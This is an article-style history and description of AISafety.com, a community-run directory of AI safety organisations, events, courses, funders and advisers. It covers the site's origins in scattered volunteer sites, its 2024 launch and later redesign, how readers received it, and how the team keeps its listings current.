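# AISafety.com: a single hub for AI safety resources

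## The separate sites and the launch of the hub in 2024

AISafety.com is a website that lists organisations, events, training programs, communities, courses, funders, jobs and advisers in AI safety, the field that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. The site's focus is narrower than the field's. Its homepage, *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, describes the lists as "focused on preventing human extinction from AI". Most of the pages are directories, such as the page on funders and the list of advisers who offer free one-to-one calls. The site is mainly for newcomers, and *New homepage for AI safety resources*, a post about a later redesign, describes it as a way for them to "navigate the space". People who already work in AI safety can also use the lists to look up a funder or an event.

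The site took on this role in May 2024. Until then, several of the lists were on separate sites, most of which belonged to Alignment Ecosystem Development (AED), a nonprofit group of volunteers who build and maintain online tools for AI safety. This is a form of field-building, which is work that helps a research or policy field grow, such as recruiting, training, funding and connecting people. AED's volunteers gather on a Discord server, an online chat space, and the group held monthly calls where people pitched projects and others signed up to help. AED had little money, and wrote in a 2024 fundraiser that it had "primarily self-funded for most of our history". One of its main organisers, who goes by the name plex, has described doing the work self-funded for "quite a few years". According to *Volunteer*, a page on the partner site AISafety.info, one reason for relying on unpaid help is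 that a funding shortage in AI safety holds back field-building.

### The separate sites

The sites grew out of a stock of web addresses that plex had begun buying for possible AI safety projects, to keep them from speculators. *Anti-squatted AI x-risk domains index* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) puts the first year's cost at about $200, which plex paid personally. By the time of a follow-up post, *ea.domains*, plex had spent $544.14 on spare addresses that other people could claim for free, and another $1,542.62 on addresses for particular projects. plex planned to build useful things without first asking for a grant, and hoped that someone would pay for them afterwards. Three addresses were already in use: aisafety.community, aisafety.training and aisafety.world. Because addresses were so cheap, a volunteer with an idea for a list could give it its own site, which probably helps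 explain why the lists were so scattered.

aisafety.community, a database of groups that people could join, was running by January 2023. New groups were appearing quickly, both online and in person, and plex, in *A living document of AI safety communities*, written with a co-author, called a list of them all "a low-hanging fruit". JJ Hepburn of AI Safety Support, an organisation that gave free career coaching to people entering the field, provided the address. Anyone with an account was supposed to be able to edit the entries. In practice the first readers could not save their changes, and plex spent some time on the permissions before they worked. There was also some doubt about the whole idea. On LessWrong, a forum where many people in AI safety write, the moderators did not at first promote the post to the front page. A reply under *aisafety.community*, the LessWrong version, puts this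 down to their experience that such documents go out of date, and adds that AED regarded upkeep as one of its top priorities.

aisafety.training also came from AI Safety Support. The organisation had kept an internal document of programs, conferences and other events for its coaching calls. In January 2023, *Announcing aisafety.training* introduced a public version. Visitors could see application deadlines, a timeline and a full table, report a missing program through a form, and send corrections by email. AI Safety Support hoped the site would make people less dependent on word of mouth and help organisers avoid clashes when planning events. AED built the front end and took on maintenance.

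A reader commented under that announcement that they were "waiting for the day" when all their AI safety bookmarks would fit into "just one website". Someone replied "I'm working on it" and pointed to aisafety.world, which was then unfinished. A reader of the communities post similarly wished for "an inventory of EA inventories" (EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good). Two comments are weak evidence of demand, but the bookmarks comment predates the hub by more than a year and came from someone who already knew several of the lists and was annoyed that there were so many.

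aisafety.world opened in spring 2023 as an illustrated map of the field. plex got the project off the ground and wrote the terms of a prize for it, the organisation Nonlinear paid the prize money, and a contributor named Hamish made the map. In *AISafety.world is a map of the AIS ecosystem*, Hamish described what it covered: research organisations, blogs, podcasts, YouTube channels, training programs, career support and funders. Hovering over an item brought up a short description, and clicking on it opened the organisation's own page. The entries came from a spreadsheet on which anyone could leave a comment. The map brought much of the field into one view, but Hamish still had to finish the post with links to three more sites, aisafety.training, aisafety.community and aisafety.video, the last of these a list of talks and podcasts by Jakub Kraus. Asked how the map would pay its way in future,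 Hamish knew of no plans.

AED's website, alignment.dev, matched volunteers with projects. The project board was a table of work that needed help, which people could also open in Coda, a tool for shared documents. EA Opportunity Board's *Help Improve the AI Alignment Ecosystem by Supporting these Projects (Various Opportunities)* advertised the board to software engineers, researchers, communicators and organisers. The work was remote and ranged from volunteering to internships and part-time roles.

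The origins of the Future Funding List, a list of funders that AED maintained, are less clear. AED did not include it among the ten projects it counted as its own in the 2024 fundraiser. The closest entry was Grantmakers for AI Alignment, a network of people who give out grants. According to the same fundraiser, AED, which worked with volunteers, had built a careers site, aisafety.careers, but had not launched it because nobody was available to handle the content.

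### The domain before 2024

Søren Elverlin, the owner of AISafety.com, founded the group AI Safety Danmark in 2016 and bought the domain in 2017, according to the team's *About us* page. He also ran a weekly reading group, which seems to be slightly older than the site. An early invitation on LessWrong, *AI Safety Reading Group*, for a meeting on Wednesday 1 February (a date that fits 2017), gives a different address, airca.dk, for the list of articles the group had covered.

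By the time of a later invitation, also titled *AI Safety Reading Group*, the list had moved to AISafety.com. The group met on Skype, where members introduced themselves, someone summarised an article, and a discussion followed. Guests included some of the field's better-known researchers, such as Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah and Eric Drexler. Elverlin also used the site for other work, including a *Map of the AI Safety Community* in the style of a fantasy atlas, where the size of each town reflected Elverlin's view of how much an organisation contributed. Before the rebuild, then, the site held a reading group's archive and at least some of Elverlin's posts, rather than a set of directories. The reading group continued after the rebuild. Its session 327 discussed a review of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and by then members met in a virtual coworking space instead of on Skype.

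### The launch

AED's 2024 fundraiser describes AISafety.com as a site being rebuilt to become "the central hub for AI safety". Elverlin, plex and colleagues (2024) announced the new site in *AISafety.com*, posted on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2024. The other two authors were Bryce Robertson, who handled testing and resources, and Melissa Samworth, who designed the site and built the front end. The credits list Elverlin as "project owner and funder", a developer known as nemo as back-end lead, and 18 volunteers, including plex.

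In the announcement, Elverlin and colleagues wrote that courses, communities, funders and the rest already existed, but people often told them that they had "trouble finding the right resources". Alignment Ecosystem Development's *AISafety.com Fundraiser* adds that people also struggled to keep track of what they had found. Neither text offers a survey or a count, so the case rests on what the team had heard in conversation. Their account fits the comment about bookmarks and Hamish's need to end a post about one directory with links to three others.

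The remedy was a "list-of-lists", a single site with a page for each kind of resource, which community members would maintain and curate. It was meant to give the field a shared reference by making the lists easier to find, and to be an entry point for newcomers, "capable of funneling people towards understanding and contributing". These aims conflict to some extent, because each new entry improves the reference, but a newcomer facing hundreds of entries may not know where to start. The team came to a similar view, and wrote when they redesigned the homepage that the earlier version "basically just threw a bunch of resources at the user".

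Much of what went onto the site already existed elsewhere. The credits in the announcement make it possible to trace most of the parts:

| Part of the hub in May 2024 | Where it came from | Who ran the original |
|---|---|---|
| Communities | aisafety.community | AED |
| Map | aisafety.world | AED, with Hamish |
| Events and training | AED's events and training projects, including aisafety.training | AED, using AI Safety Support's database |
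| Volunteer projects | Project board at alignment.dev | AED |
| Funders | Future Funding List | AED |
| Jobs | 80,000 Hours job board | 80,000 Hours |
| Introductory video | 80,000 Hours' own introduction | 80,000 Hours |
| Reading guide | AISafety.info | Aprillion (Peter Hozák) |

The hub's team took jobs from the job board of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, and adapted its video with permission. They embedded AISafety.info's reading guide, so visitors read it inside the hub. The credits list no outside source for the list of courses. Most of the table consists of the five directories from AED, and for those the launch mostly brought volunteers' existing work under one name and one design.

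### AISafety.com and AISafety.info

The names AISafety.info and AISafety.com are easy to confuse. AISafety.info explains AI risk. Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos on the subject, leads it, and volunteers write answers to common questions, such as what AI safety is and why anyone should worry. AISafety.info's *What are some other introductions to AI safety?* gives the number of articles as more than 300, and the site also has a chatbot that answers questions. AISafety.com is for people who want to find something to do, join or apply for. Its homepage links to AISafety.info for visitors who first want to learn about the problem. The sites have separate leaders but share some people and material, and AED supports both.

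### AED's changing account of the hub

In the 2024 fundraiser, AED listed AISafety.com separately, below its ten projects, and called it a "close partner project". By 2025, AED's profile on the same donation platform listed the hub first among its "current key projects" and repeated the two aims of the launch, to be a landing page for newcomers and a central hub for everyone else. The profile no longer mentions aisafety.training, aisafety.world or aisafety.community, which each had an entry in 2024. plex has also described the map, the list of funders and the newsletter on events and training as parts of AISafety.com.

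The directories moved to the hub at different times. *Map of AI Safety v2* (Robertson, 2025) announced the second version of the map, which went live on the hub in April 2025. The hub also hosts the database of funders, which supplies the entries for a newsletter that the team introduced in *New AI safety funding newsletter*. Volunteers once went to AED's table, but the link on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board now leads to the hub's project page, *Volunteer projects*. In March 2026 that page still listed AED's monthly call, with the status "Paused".

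The events and training listings took longer to move off their original sites. In *Weekly newsletter for AI safety events and training programs*, the team announced that it had merged the newsletters of aisafety.training and its companion site, aisafety.events. The team described both as working sites that the new newsletter would help more people use, and mentioned only "as a side note" that the hub now had a merged version of the listings. The post does not mention closing the older sites or redirecting their visitors, and it is unclear whether all the old addresses now lead to AISafety.com.

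## What the site lists and how its main directories work

By April 2026 the hub had 11 resource pages. *Resources for starting and growing an AI safety org* (Robertson, Elverlin and colleagues, 2026) lists them all, including advisers, media channels, a donation guide and a toolkit for founders, as well as the directories from the launch. Most of the pages list names, with a sentence or two about each and a few standard facts such as a deadline or a place. The directories differ mainly in which facts they give and how quickly those facts go out of date.

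### The map

The first version of the map drew its data from a spreadsheet. Version 2 followed in April 2025. Robertson wrote that user feedback had convinced the team that the first map was useful enough to justify making a better organised and better designed one.

The new map has 16 areas, one for each category. Three are for conceptual research, empirical research and capabilities research (work that makes AI systems more powerful). Governance, strategy, forecasting and advocacy each have an area, as do funding, research support, career support, and training and education. The other five are for blogs, newsletters, podcasts, videos and general resources.

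An organisation can belong to several categories. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI and also makes grants, is listed under advocacy, governance and funding. The map also includes OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as developers of advanced AI, so being listed is not an endorsement. In March 2026, the description of OpenAI included the remark that roughly half of its safety researchers had left during 2024.

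Discontinued projects go into a "graveyard", because the team thought it was worth keeping them visible. This is probably most useful to someone about to start a similar project who wants to know who has already tried. Below the map, the same data appears as a searchable list of cards, which is quicker for visitors who already know the name they want. When version 2 launched, the team was also considering a button to recentre the map, a link to the underlying data in Airtable (an online database tool) and large printed copies for offices and event venues.

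Soon after the launch, a reader asked whether the team had deliberately left out Tarbell, which makes grants for journalism about AI. Robertson said the omission wasn't deliberate and added Tarbell to the map. It was already on the funders page, which suggests that the team was filling in the two lists separately, at least at that time. Robertson also found additions by reading the forums. When Trajectory Labs announced an AI safety office in Toronto, for example, Robertson commented that it was now on the map.

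The map shows who works in the field but has little about what they have found. *More AI safety research and project ideas I haven't seen* proposes a live, visual database of research questions with the latest progress on each, and mentions the hub's map as one of the closest existing resources. Visitors can use the map to find groups that do empirical research, but have to check those groups' own sites to learn which problems they have solved.

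### Events and training

Events and training programs go out of date faster than anything else on the site, so the team covers them with both a newsletter and a directory. *Weekly newsletter for AI safety events and training programs* dates from 3 May 2024. The newsletter contains only new announcements and refers readers to the directory for other upcoming events and programs. Each entry has a name, dates, a location or "online", a short description and any application deadline in bold.

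The number of events and training programs in the newsletter, now called *AI Safety Events & Training*, varies a lot from week to week. The issue of 29 May 2026 had eight events and no new training programs. The next week's issue had five events and twelve programs, although eight of the twelve were different dates of bootcamps and courses by two organisations, ML4Good and Iliad. The issue of 12 June had three events: an online seminar on automated oversight, a competition to build lie detectors for language models, and a protest in San Francisco calling on AI companies to commit to a conditional pause.

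The directory was much less polished than the newsletter for its first two years. *See all upcoming AI safety events and training programs*, the post that announced its redesign in summer 2026, describes the old page as "basically a collection of Airtable embeds". The team had put tables from its database straight onto the page, so visitors saw Airtable's layout and a limited set of facts.

In the redesign, the team split the page into one for events and one for training programs, and began to add details such as how much experience a program expects and its cost or stipend. These details matter to applicants because a three-month fellowship might pay a stipend or charge a fee, and a beginner could otherwise spend an evening applying to a program that only takes people with doctorates.

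The team also added a list of recurring training programs, which users had long requested. Someone who has just missed a deadline can use it to see which programs are likely to come back and plan for them. A list of upcoming programs is not much help in that situation, because a program may disappear from it until the next round opens.

Around October 2026, Robertson made two feeds at a reader's request, one for events and one for training. Other software can read these streams of updates automatically, so people can follow new listings in a feed reader without visiting the site or signing up for emails.

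### Communities

The communities list at first covered mostly online groups. An update under *aisafety.community*, the post about the original database, reports 49 online communities and 12 student groups, and one reader asked for a column to separate online groups from those that meet in person. In 2025 the hub added an interactive world map of in-person groups. Robertson put their number at over 100 in *Bryce Robertson's Shortform*.

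The map was meant to help newcomers find their nearest group and established members meet people when they travel. It also shows roughly where the field has a presence, although a gap could mean that a place has no group or that nobody has told the team about one. Below the map is a searchable list of all groups, in person and online.

In a spring 2026 build of the site, each entry in *Communities* has a description and lists the group's platform, how active it is, and whether AI safety is its main focus or only part of it. The platform can be a chat service such as Discord or Slack, or "local" for groups that meet in person. Activity ranges from "very active" to "inactive". AI Safety Tokyo, which holds a monthly study group, is local, very active and mainly about AI safety. LessWrong is a very active forum that focuses only partly on AI safety.

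The activity rating is the most useful of the three for a newcomer, who otherwise couldn't tell whether a chat server with an inviting description has been silent for a year. The page does not explain how the team decides the ratings, but the team does give unfavorable ones. It rated the Alignment Ecosystem Slack, an invite-only group whose contact is plex, as inactive.

### Volunteer projects

The projects page grew out of AED's project board, and Robertson looked for more entries in old blog posts. Several people had published lists of field-building ideas in 2022 and early 2023. Akash's *AI Safety field-building projects I'd like to see* described 11 projects, including a worldwide talent search for researchers and contests on small parts of the alignment problem. Severin wrote *AGI safety field building projects I'd like to see* after a two-week retreat in December 2022, inspired by Akash's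 list and a similar one by Ryan Kidd.

Robertson wrote to all three authors about adding their ideas to the hub and asked what they would change, since the posts were by then around two years old. An idea from 2022 might have become a funded organisation in the meantime, or someone might have tried it and given up. The page also includes part of an older database of effective altruism projects, probably *EA and AI Safety Projects*, an Airtable base where people could submit an idea or offer to work on one. Robertson confirmed that the hub maintains the AI safety part of that database and believed that nobody maintains the rest.

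An entry in *Volunteer projects* has a short description, a contact and a status, which is "active", "paused" or "seeking owner". "Seeking owner" means that somebody has proposed the project but nobody is running it. One such project is a platform to match prospective AI safety PhD students with possible supervisors, and its contact is Madhusudhan Pathak.

Some projects need help even though their status doesn't mark them as seeking an owner. In March 2026, the Alignment Research Dataset, a collection of texts about alignment that other projects use, was listed as "active" but described as needing a maintainer. TRecursive, a set of tree-like maps of AI safety research, was "paused", and its founder was looking for a successor.

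A short entry also leaves out details the original authors thought were important. Akash warned that the 11 projects needed people with particular skills and that some could do harm if done badly, and listed the skills required for each of the main ones. The hub's entries have no separate place for skills or risks, although some descriptions mention the kind of help a project wants.

People also disagreed under Akash's post about whether to start new projects at all. One commenter thought that competent people were already working on almost all the ideas, and that a newcomer would usually do better to join them. Akash replied that people often see one or two projects in an area and wrongly assume that it is covered. If three to seven teams were working on a problem, Akash expected no more than two to succeed. The projects page is useful on either view, since it lists both running projects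 that need volunteers and ideas that nobody has taken up.

### The other pages

Courses, funders and jobs have been on the site from the start. The courses page, *Self-study*, lists each course with its creator and one or more categories: introductory, technical alignment, governance or strategy. The jobs page needs the least work from the team because it is a filtered part of the 80,000 Hours job board and updates automatically.

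Visitors to the *Funding* page can filter funders by type, by who can receive the money and by whether they are accepting applications. Entries include the closing date if a round has one. The list also keeps funders that are closed or no longer active, such as Lightspeed Grants, which gave out $8 million in 2023 and has been inactive since. Keeping them saves applicants from pursuing a fund they saw in an old post, but it makes the list look longer than the number of funders they can apply to, so the filter for open applications is important.

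In January 2026 the team added a second newsletter, about funding. People running AI safety projects had complained about the hassle of tracking funders and their application windows, according to *New AI safety funding newsletter*. The team planned to send the newsletter about twice a month, listing new opportunities and those about to close.

A reader of Robertson's shortform page had asked for the share of applications that each funder approved in the past year. The reader had talked to many people, often software engineers with financial responsibilities, who wanted to enter the field but did not feel safe leaving a job without some idea of their chances. Robertson added the idea to the team's feedback database, but wondered whether a low approval rate might put people off. It might, but someone who gives up a salary on a false impression of the odds is worse off than someone discouraged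 by the true ones. In spring 2026, entries on the funders page did not include approval rates.

The advisers page dates from January 2025. The post that announced it, *14+ AI Safety Advisors You Can Speak to*, uses Robertson's job on the site as an example of how a conversation can help a newcomer, since the job came about largely through a call with 80,000 Hours. Many people did not know that such calls existed. People in the field who want to offer them can set up an online booking calendar and register through a form. One reader offered in the comments to talk to people from Australia and New Zealand, and Robertson got in touch to arrange a listing.

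A page called Stay Informed followed later in 2025, which the team now describes as a list of media channels. It lists recommended blogs, books, podcasts, newsletters and other sources, which visitors can filter by format. The donation guide is older, since a reader mentioned it in a comment on Robertson's April 2025 post about the map. The reader had made a small donation because of the guide, but had not noticed at first that the name of a recommended fund was a link. Robertson thought the links had become harder to see after the team brightened the surrounding text.

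Robertson and colleagues announced the founder toolkit, the site's 11th page, on 19 April 2026. They argued that a shortage of organisations was at least partly holding AI safety back. The idea came largely from Ryan Kidd, who kept sending the same links to people who were thinking of starting an organisation. A reader had also suggested a page on entrepreneurship earlier, but Robertson put some of that reader's links on the funders page instead.

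*Founder Toolkit* lists incubators, venture capital firms, articles and tools, and fiscal sponsors, which are established nonprofits that handle money and administration for projects that have no legal entity. Several of the incubators and investors are also on the funders page, which is reasonable because a founder might not think to look for an incubator in a list of grants.

### A newcomer's route

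Suppose a software developer in Toronto came to the site in late May 2026, worried about AI but with no background in AI safety. In the introductory category of the courses page, they would have found a 75-minute course from Google DeepMind and a very short one from BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs AI safety courses.

The communities page lists Toronto AI Safety with a rating of "very active" and a description that mentions informal presentations, debate and practical coding. The group would suit a programmer who wants to meet people.

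The events and training page also had some options. *AI Safety Events & Training* for those weeks lists an online meetup on 3 June for people in Canada, open to anyone curious, and an AI policy hackathon in Toronto on 13 June. Suitable training was harder to find. Of the twelve programs announced on 5 June, one was an online reading course that closed for enrolment two days later. ML4Good's technical bootcamps welcomed all backgrounds but took place in England and France, and Iliad wanted people with a doctorate or similar experience for one of its programs. The developer would have had to read each description to learn this, because the team only began listing entry requirements and cost separately from the descriptions that summer.

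### What gets listed

The team does not seem to have published general criteria for what belongs on the site or explained how it decides. The homepage, *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, calls the lists "curated", which implies that someone selects the entries, but *About us* calls the hub "comprehensive", which implies that it includes nearly everything relevant. Anyone can propose an entry with the "Suggest listing" button on each page.

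The lists are broader than the site's stated focus on human extinction. The newsletter's introduction limits it to events and programs "addressing existential risk from AI", but it also covers general effective altruism conferences where AI safety is one topic among several. The funders page includes the Thiel Fellowship, which pays young people to skip or leave college and build new things, and the page's description of it does not mention AI. An inclusive list helps people looking for funding or community, since a funder with wide interests may still pay for safety work. But newcomers cannot tell from a listing alone how relevant an entry is.

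Omissions are even harder to interpret. The reader who asked about Tarbell could not tell whether its omission was an oversight or a decision. The choice of advisers is partly explained. People can review advisers through the site, and Robertson wrote that the reviews help the team decide whom to include and in what order, though the post does not explain how much weight they carry.

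## How newcomers and advisers have received the site

The AISafety.com team has long asked readers for feedback. An early call for help, *Help us design the interface for AIsafety.com*, described a resources section of nine boxes, each with a title and room for a short summary, and asked what people would want from each. The team especially hoped to hear from people who knew little about AI, but most of the public feedback has come from people who already knew the field and were considering whether to send others to the site.

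### Feedback at the launch

In *AISafety.com*, the May 2024 launch post, the team asked readers to give percentages for how likely they were to use the site within a year and how likely they were to send it to someone. The team asked them to be "brutally honest" about their own use and, after each question, asked what would raise the figure.

One LessWrong reader put the chance of sending the site to someone at 90%, because it would be useful to many kinds of people and would show them a range of perspectives. They thought they were "not super likely" to use it themselves, since they already knew many of the resources, but they might use it when it was quicker than finding a page on another organisation's site.

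A directory is most useful to people who don't know what is in it. People who have worked in AI safety for years rarely need a list of courses, but newcomers often ask them for one, and they can send a link to the hub instead of writing the list out. Similarly, Ryan Kidd kept sending the same links to would-be founders, which led to the founder toolkit. The team has encouraged this use too. Robertson introduced the page on media channels in *Top AI safety newsletters, books, podcasts, etc* (2025) and suggested, among other uses, that field-builders send it to people who ask about books or blogs.

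Newcomers who arrive through a referral may know nothing about the site except that someone recommended it, so the first page matters a lot. Most of the LessWrong reader's requests were about that page. They wanted the menu at the top, where visitors would see it without scrolling. They also wanted more legible text, because the grey font strained their eyes on a dim laptop screen, and a line near the logo to tell newcomers who had put the resources together and why. They suggested showing a picture of the reading guide next to its link, since people might otherwise expect a dense 200-page PDF that nobody had updated in a while.

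The team later made changes that match the first three requests, but didn't say whether this comment prompted them. By April 2025 they had brightened the body text, and they worked on the menu as part of the redesign later that year. The rebuilt homepage, *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, also has the line "Maintained by AI safety community-builders" near the top. Newcomers can learn from it roughly what kind of people run the site, but not their names or that many of them are volunteers.

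A second reader thought the introductory video was excellent but ended abruptly, and wanted it to explain how AISafety.com planned to help. They also disliked some flashing images about 45 seconds in. On the Effective Altruism Forum, another enthusiastic reader asked whether anything similar existed for other causes, because resources for effective altruism were similarly scattered. The team knew of nothing as comprehensive and offered to share the code for their map.

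### The redesigned homepage

The team announced a new homepage on 5 November 2025, according to *Building the field of AI safety*, an index of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. They hoped a less overwhelming page would make people more likely to "take further steps towards entering the field".

The team had also done user research. In *New homepage for AI safety resources*, Robertson reported that many regular users knew about only one or two of the site's ten resource pages, and often found the others useful once the team showed them. Robertson did not say how many people the team had spoken to, how it had found them or what it had asked. The result is plausible, because most of the directories had started as separate sites, and someone who came for the list of funders had little reason to look around. But the site already worked for regular users, so we can learn little from the research,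 as described, about the people the redesign was mainly for, who were visitors who felt overwhelmed and never came back.

A page that overwhelms people should probably show them less, but users who have never noticed eight of the ten directories need to see more. In response, the team made the resource pages more prominent in the top navigation and gave each one a short block on the homepage, with a one-sentence description and a link to the full list.

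Some blocks also include a recommended place to start. For communities, it is the AI Alignment Slack, which the page describes as the largest real-time community. For courses, it is BlueDot Impact's, listed as the standard introduction. For funding, it is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant program that the page describes as best for medium to large projects. Newcomers can follow these recommendations instead of comparing dozens of groups or courses.

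The order of the blocks suits people who are already convinced that AI safety matters. Events and training programs come first, followed by the map, communities and courses. The link to AISafety.info, which covers the basics, comes last. This works for someone whose adviser has just explained the problem, but less well for someone who found the site through a search engine.

For about nine months, the first block on the new homepage also sent visitors to one of the site's weaker pages, the old Airtable listings. The team described these listings in *See all upcoming AI safety events and training programs* as "not very user-friendly" and replaced them in August 2026.

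### The chatbot idea

Robertson also said the team was considering a chatbot that would direct people to specific resources based on their goals, skills and location, and asked for opinions. None of the five comments on the Effective Altruism Forum addressed the idea, and the homepage did not appear to have a chatbot that December.

A later discussion shows why the team might want one. *AI safety resources and materials*, another index on the same forum, includes a question from 7 September 2026 in which a user called Rasool asked where people point newcomers who want to get involved. One person replied that general advice tends to be either too vague or very long, because what is relevant depends on someone's seniority, previous career, location and views about AI risk. They had helped write a list for AI Safety Quest, a volunteer organisation that offers guidance calls, and had settled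 on a few stable introductory resources. Another person complained about "links galore" and thought coaching programs exist largely to help people work out which links are relevant to them.

These replies were about lists of links in general, but they apply to AISafety.com, which by then had at least 11 pages of them. A chatbot could do some of the filtering at little cost. But a third person, who had done coaching, replied that they often sent most people the same links anyway. They thought it helped a little to tell someone face to face that a resource was great, and helped more to explain why it was good for a person in their position. If that is right, advisers also help by encouraging people to follow the links, and a chatbot might not be as persuasive.

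### Recommendations

The most informative response to the redesign came from Chris Lons of AI Safety Quest. Lons wrote that the site was "the single most commonly shared resource" among the organisation's Navigators, the volunteers who give its guidance calls, and that about a third of their calls could be a guided walkthrough of it. Lons gave no counts, but a description of what volunteers already did is better evidence than a prediction like the 90% figure given at the launch.

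On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader felt "significantly more comfortable" referring professionals to the site after the redesign. Robertson asked what had held them back before, but the reader did not answer in the thread. Another reader, who had used the site extensively before, called the new version a substantial improvement.

Advisers at 80,000 Hours have also recommended the site. *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?* (2025) lists 67 resources and was drawn up with the advisers to highlight what they most often recommend. AISafety.com comes first among the eight overviews of the field, although the order may not be a ranking. The list dates from June 2025, so the advisers were already recommending the site when it had its old homepage, which the team was about to replace.

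A guide to job hunting that an 80,000 Hours adviser published in May 2026 mentions AISafety.com only briefly, in a section about fellowships and jobs. It directs beginners first to 80,000 Hours' own reading list and BlueDot's courses.

Individuals recommend the site too. In *Asking for AI safety career advice*, a cognitive science undergraduate asked LessWrong for pointers. Someone replied that "the standard advice" was to look at 80,000 Hours' guide and the resources on AISafety.com, and, if the student wanted to do research, to work through the curriculum of ARENA, a technical training program. In *Lots of links*, a personal directory last updated in December 2024, Linda Linsefors instead advises overwhelmed newcomers to contact AI Safety Quest. Its volunteers share AISafety.com more than anything else, so some of those newcomers probably end up on the hub anyway, with someone to help them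 through it.

Many of these recommendations come from a fairly small network. The hub's *Advisors* page lists both 80,000 Hours and AI Safety Quest, and the hub takes its job listings from 80,000 Hours. The recommendations can still be sincere, since advisers talk to newcomers all the time and would have little reason to keep sending them to a site they found useless. But the organisations that praise the hub also get visitors from it, and none has published a comparison with other starting points.

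### What the comments can show

In forum comments, a reader with a dim screen found the grey text hard to read, and another reported a technical problem after Robertson announced the map of local communities. Robertson suspected a browser extension and offered to troubleshoot privately, and the reader agreed that their browser, Brave, was probably to blame. The comments also show that some established members of the field think the site is good enough to share with others.

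The forum comments are much less informative about newcomers. People who comment on these forums have usually followed AI safety for a while, and a newcomer who gives up on the site after a minute is unlikely to create an account to explain why. The comments also can't show whether people who receive a link open it, join a group or apply for anything. The reader who wanted approval rates on the funders page acknowledged a similar limitation. They had never talked to anyone overconfident about getting funding, but called this "my own idiosyncratic sample". Robertson added this observation to the team's feedback records as context.

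The site has also received little feedback. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers vote on posts, the announcement of aisafety.world in 2023 had 194 points and that of aisafety.training had 111, according to *Building the field of AI safety*. The second version of the map had 59 points and the new homepage had 22. Interest may have fallen, but people may also be less excited by an improvement to a site they already know than by a new site. Votes on an announcement are a poor measure of how many people later use the site.

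### Traffic and use in research

The only public figure for the site's traffic appears to be an estimate by Similarweb (2025), a web analytics company, of 38,800 visits in October 2025, the month before the redesign. That is slightly more than the 31,600 for the site of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, but far below the 279,500 for the Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss technical work, and the 1.8 million for LessWrong. One person can account for many visits, and estimates like these can be quite inaccurate for small sites.

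Still, the number of visits is large compared with the field. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 1,100 people work full-time on AI safety. If they accounted for all the visits, each would have opened the site about 35 times that month, which would be surprising if, as the launch commenter thought, people who know the field don't need it much. Commenters thought McAleese had missed a lot of people, and some of the visits may be automated, but a good share of the human visitors probably come from outside the field's workforce. That would fit a site for newcomers, though it doesn't show whether they found what they needed.

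The team seems to want more users and to know more about them. In March 2026 the hub's own entry in *Volunteer projects* included a request for help with user research and testing, promotion, and search engine optimisation (making a site rank higher in search results).

The map could also help researchers measure the field, but McAleese's analysis does not credit it as a source. McAleese found organisations with Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, estimated staff numbers from their websites, and thanked Ryan Kidd for sharing data. The analysis listed 70 technical organisations and 45 non-technical ones. One commenter thought dozens more were missing, and McAleese replied that the organisations they named had never come up in the search. The map does not give staff numbers, so it could not have replaced this work, but it would have been an easy way to check the list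 for gaps.

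## Who maintains the site, who pays for it and how it is kept current

Lists of courses, funders and local groups go out of date and mislead people, sometimes within months, when a funder closes its applications or a group stops meeting. Robertson (January 2025) described this in *Bryce Robertson's Quick takes* as a challenge for AI safety field-building in general. The hub's team therefore spends a lot of time keeping its lists current.

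For roughly the first eight months after the launch, the team mostly updated listings when it happened to learn of a change. This took little effort, but it probably worked better for adding new entries than for removing outdated ones, because organisations usually announce new programs but often shut down without an announcement.

### The sweep schedule

To catch what it had been missing, the team added a schedule of sweeps, in which someone goes through the whole database for a page. Robertson published these intervals:

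| Page | Scheduled checks |
|---|---|
| Events and training | Twice a week: look for new events and programs. Every two weeks: add newly announced dates and check application deadlines |
| Funders | Every two weeks: check whether applications are open. Every three months: general sweep |
| Map | Every month: test the links. Every three months: general sweep |
| Projects | Every three months: general sweep. Every six months: ask the owners of active projects for an update |
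| Communities | Every three months: general sweep. Possibly every six months: ask organisers for an update |
| Courses | Every three months: general sweep |
| Advisers | Every three months: general sweep |
| Donation guide | Every three months: test the links. Every six months: review the whole guide |
| Jobs | None, because the listings update automatically from the 80,000 Hours job board |

This adds up to about 200 scheduled checks a year, about 130 of them for events and training. The emphasis makes sense because a visitor who sees a program a week after its deadline has lost the chance to apply. A course that closes the day after a check could stay on the site for almost three months, but a visitor who clicks on it loses only a few minutes.

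Robertson called the schedule a minimum, and the team still updates the site as soon as it hears of a change. The schedule is older than the pages on media channels and for founders, and the team does not appear to have published intervals for those pages. The team also doesn't seem to publish a log of completed sweeps, so outsiders can't easily tell how closely it follows the schedule.

Each page has a "last updated" date. One reader had noticed it only by accident, because it was in such an unusual place, and warned that visitors who missed it wouldn't know the lists were current. Robertson then moved it to just below the page title. The date is useful, although a recent one could mean either that the whole page was checked or that a single entry was changed.

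### Corrections and additions

Between sweeps, the team relies partly on visitors. Each directory has a "Suggest listing" button, and *About us* has a button for suggesting corrections. At the launch, the team also invited people to report problems in its issue tracker. A volunteer who goes by agucova supplied a number of the entries for the map of local communities.

Robertson also adds items announced on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, as with Trajectory Labs, and often leaves a short comment to say so. Organisations can learn from these comments that they are listed, and the comments probably bring the hub some visitors. In mid-2025, Robertson added a security bootcamp to the events page and newsletter, a group called Aether to the map and the communities page, and a post about European Union grants of up to €9.08 million to the funders page. Robertson has also added an AI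 policy course and a conference in Mexico City, and updated the entry for a career-advice service that had just relaunched.

This habit favours organisations that post on these two forums. Groups that announce their work only in another language, or only on their own websites, are more likely to depend on someone filling in the form.

### The team

*About us* lists four core members, all of whom were also credited at launch. Elverlin is now project lead and back-end developer, and nemo, who led back-end work at launch, is not among the four. Samworth still handles design and the front end.

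Robertson's role has grown the most, from handling testing and resources to being project manager. Robertson's Effective Altruism Forum profile also describes the job as leading AED. plex's title is now founder and adviser.

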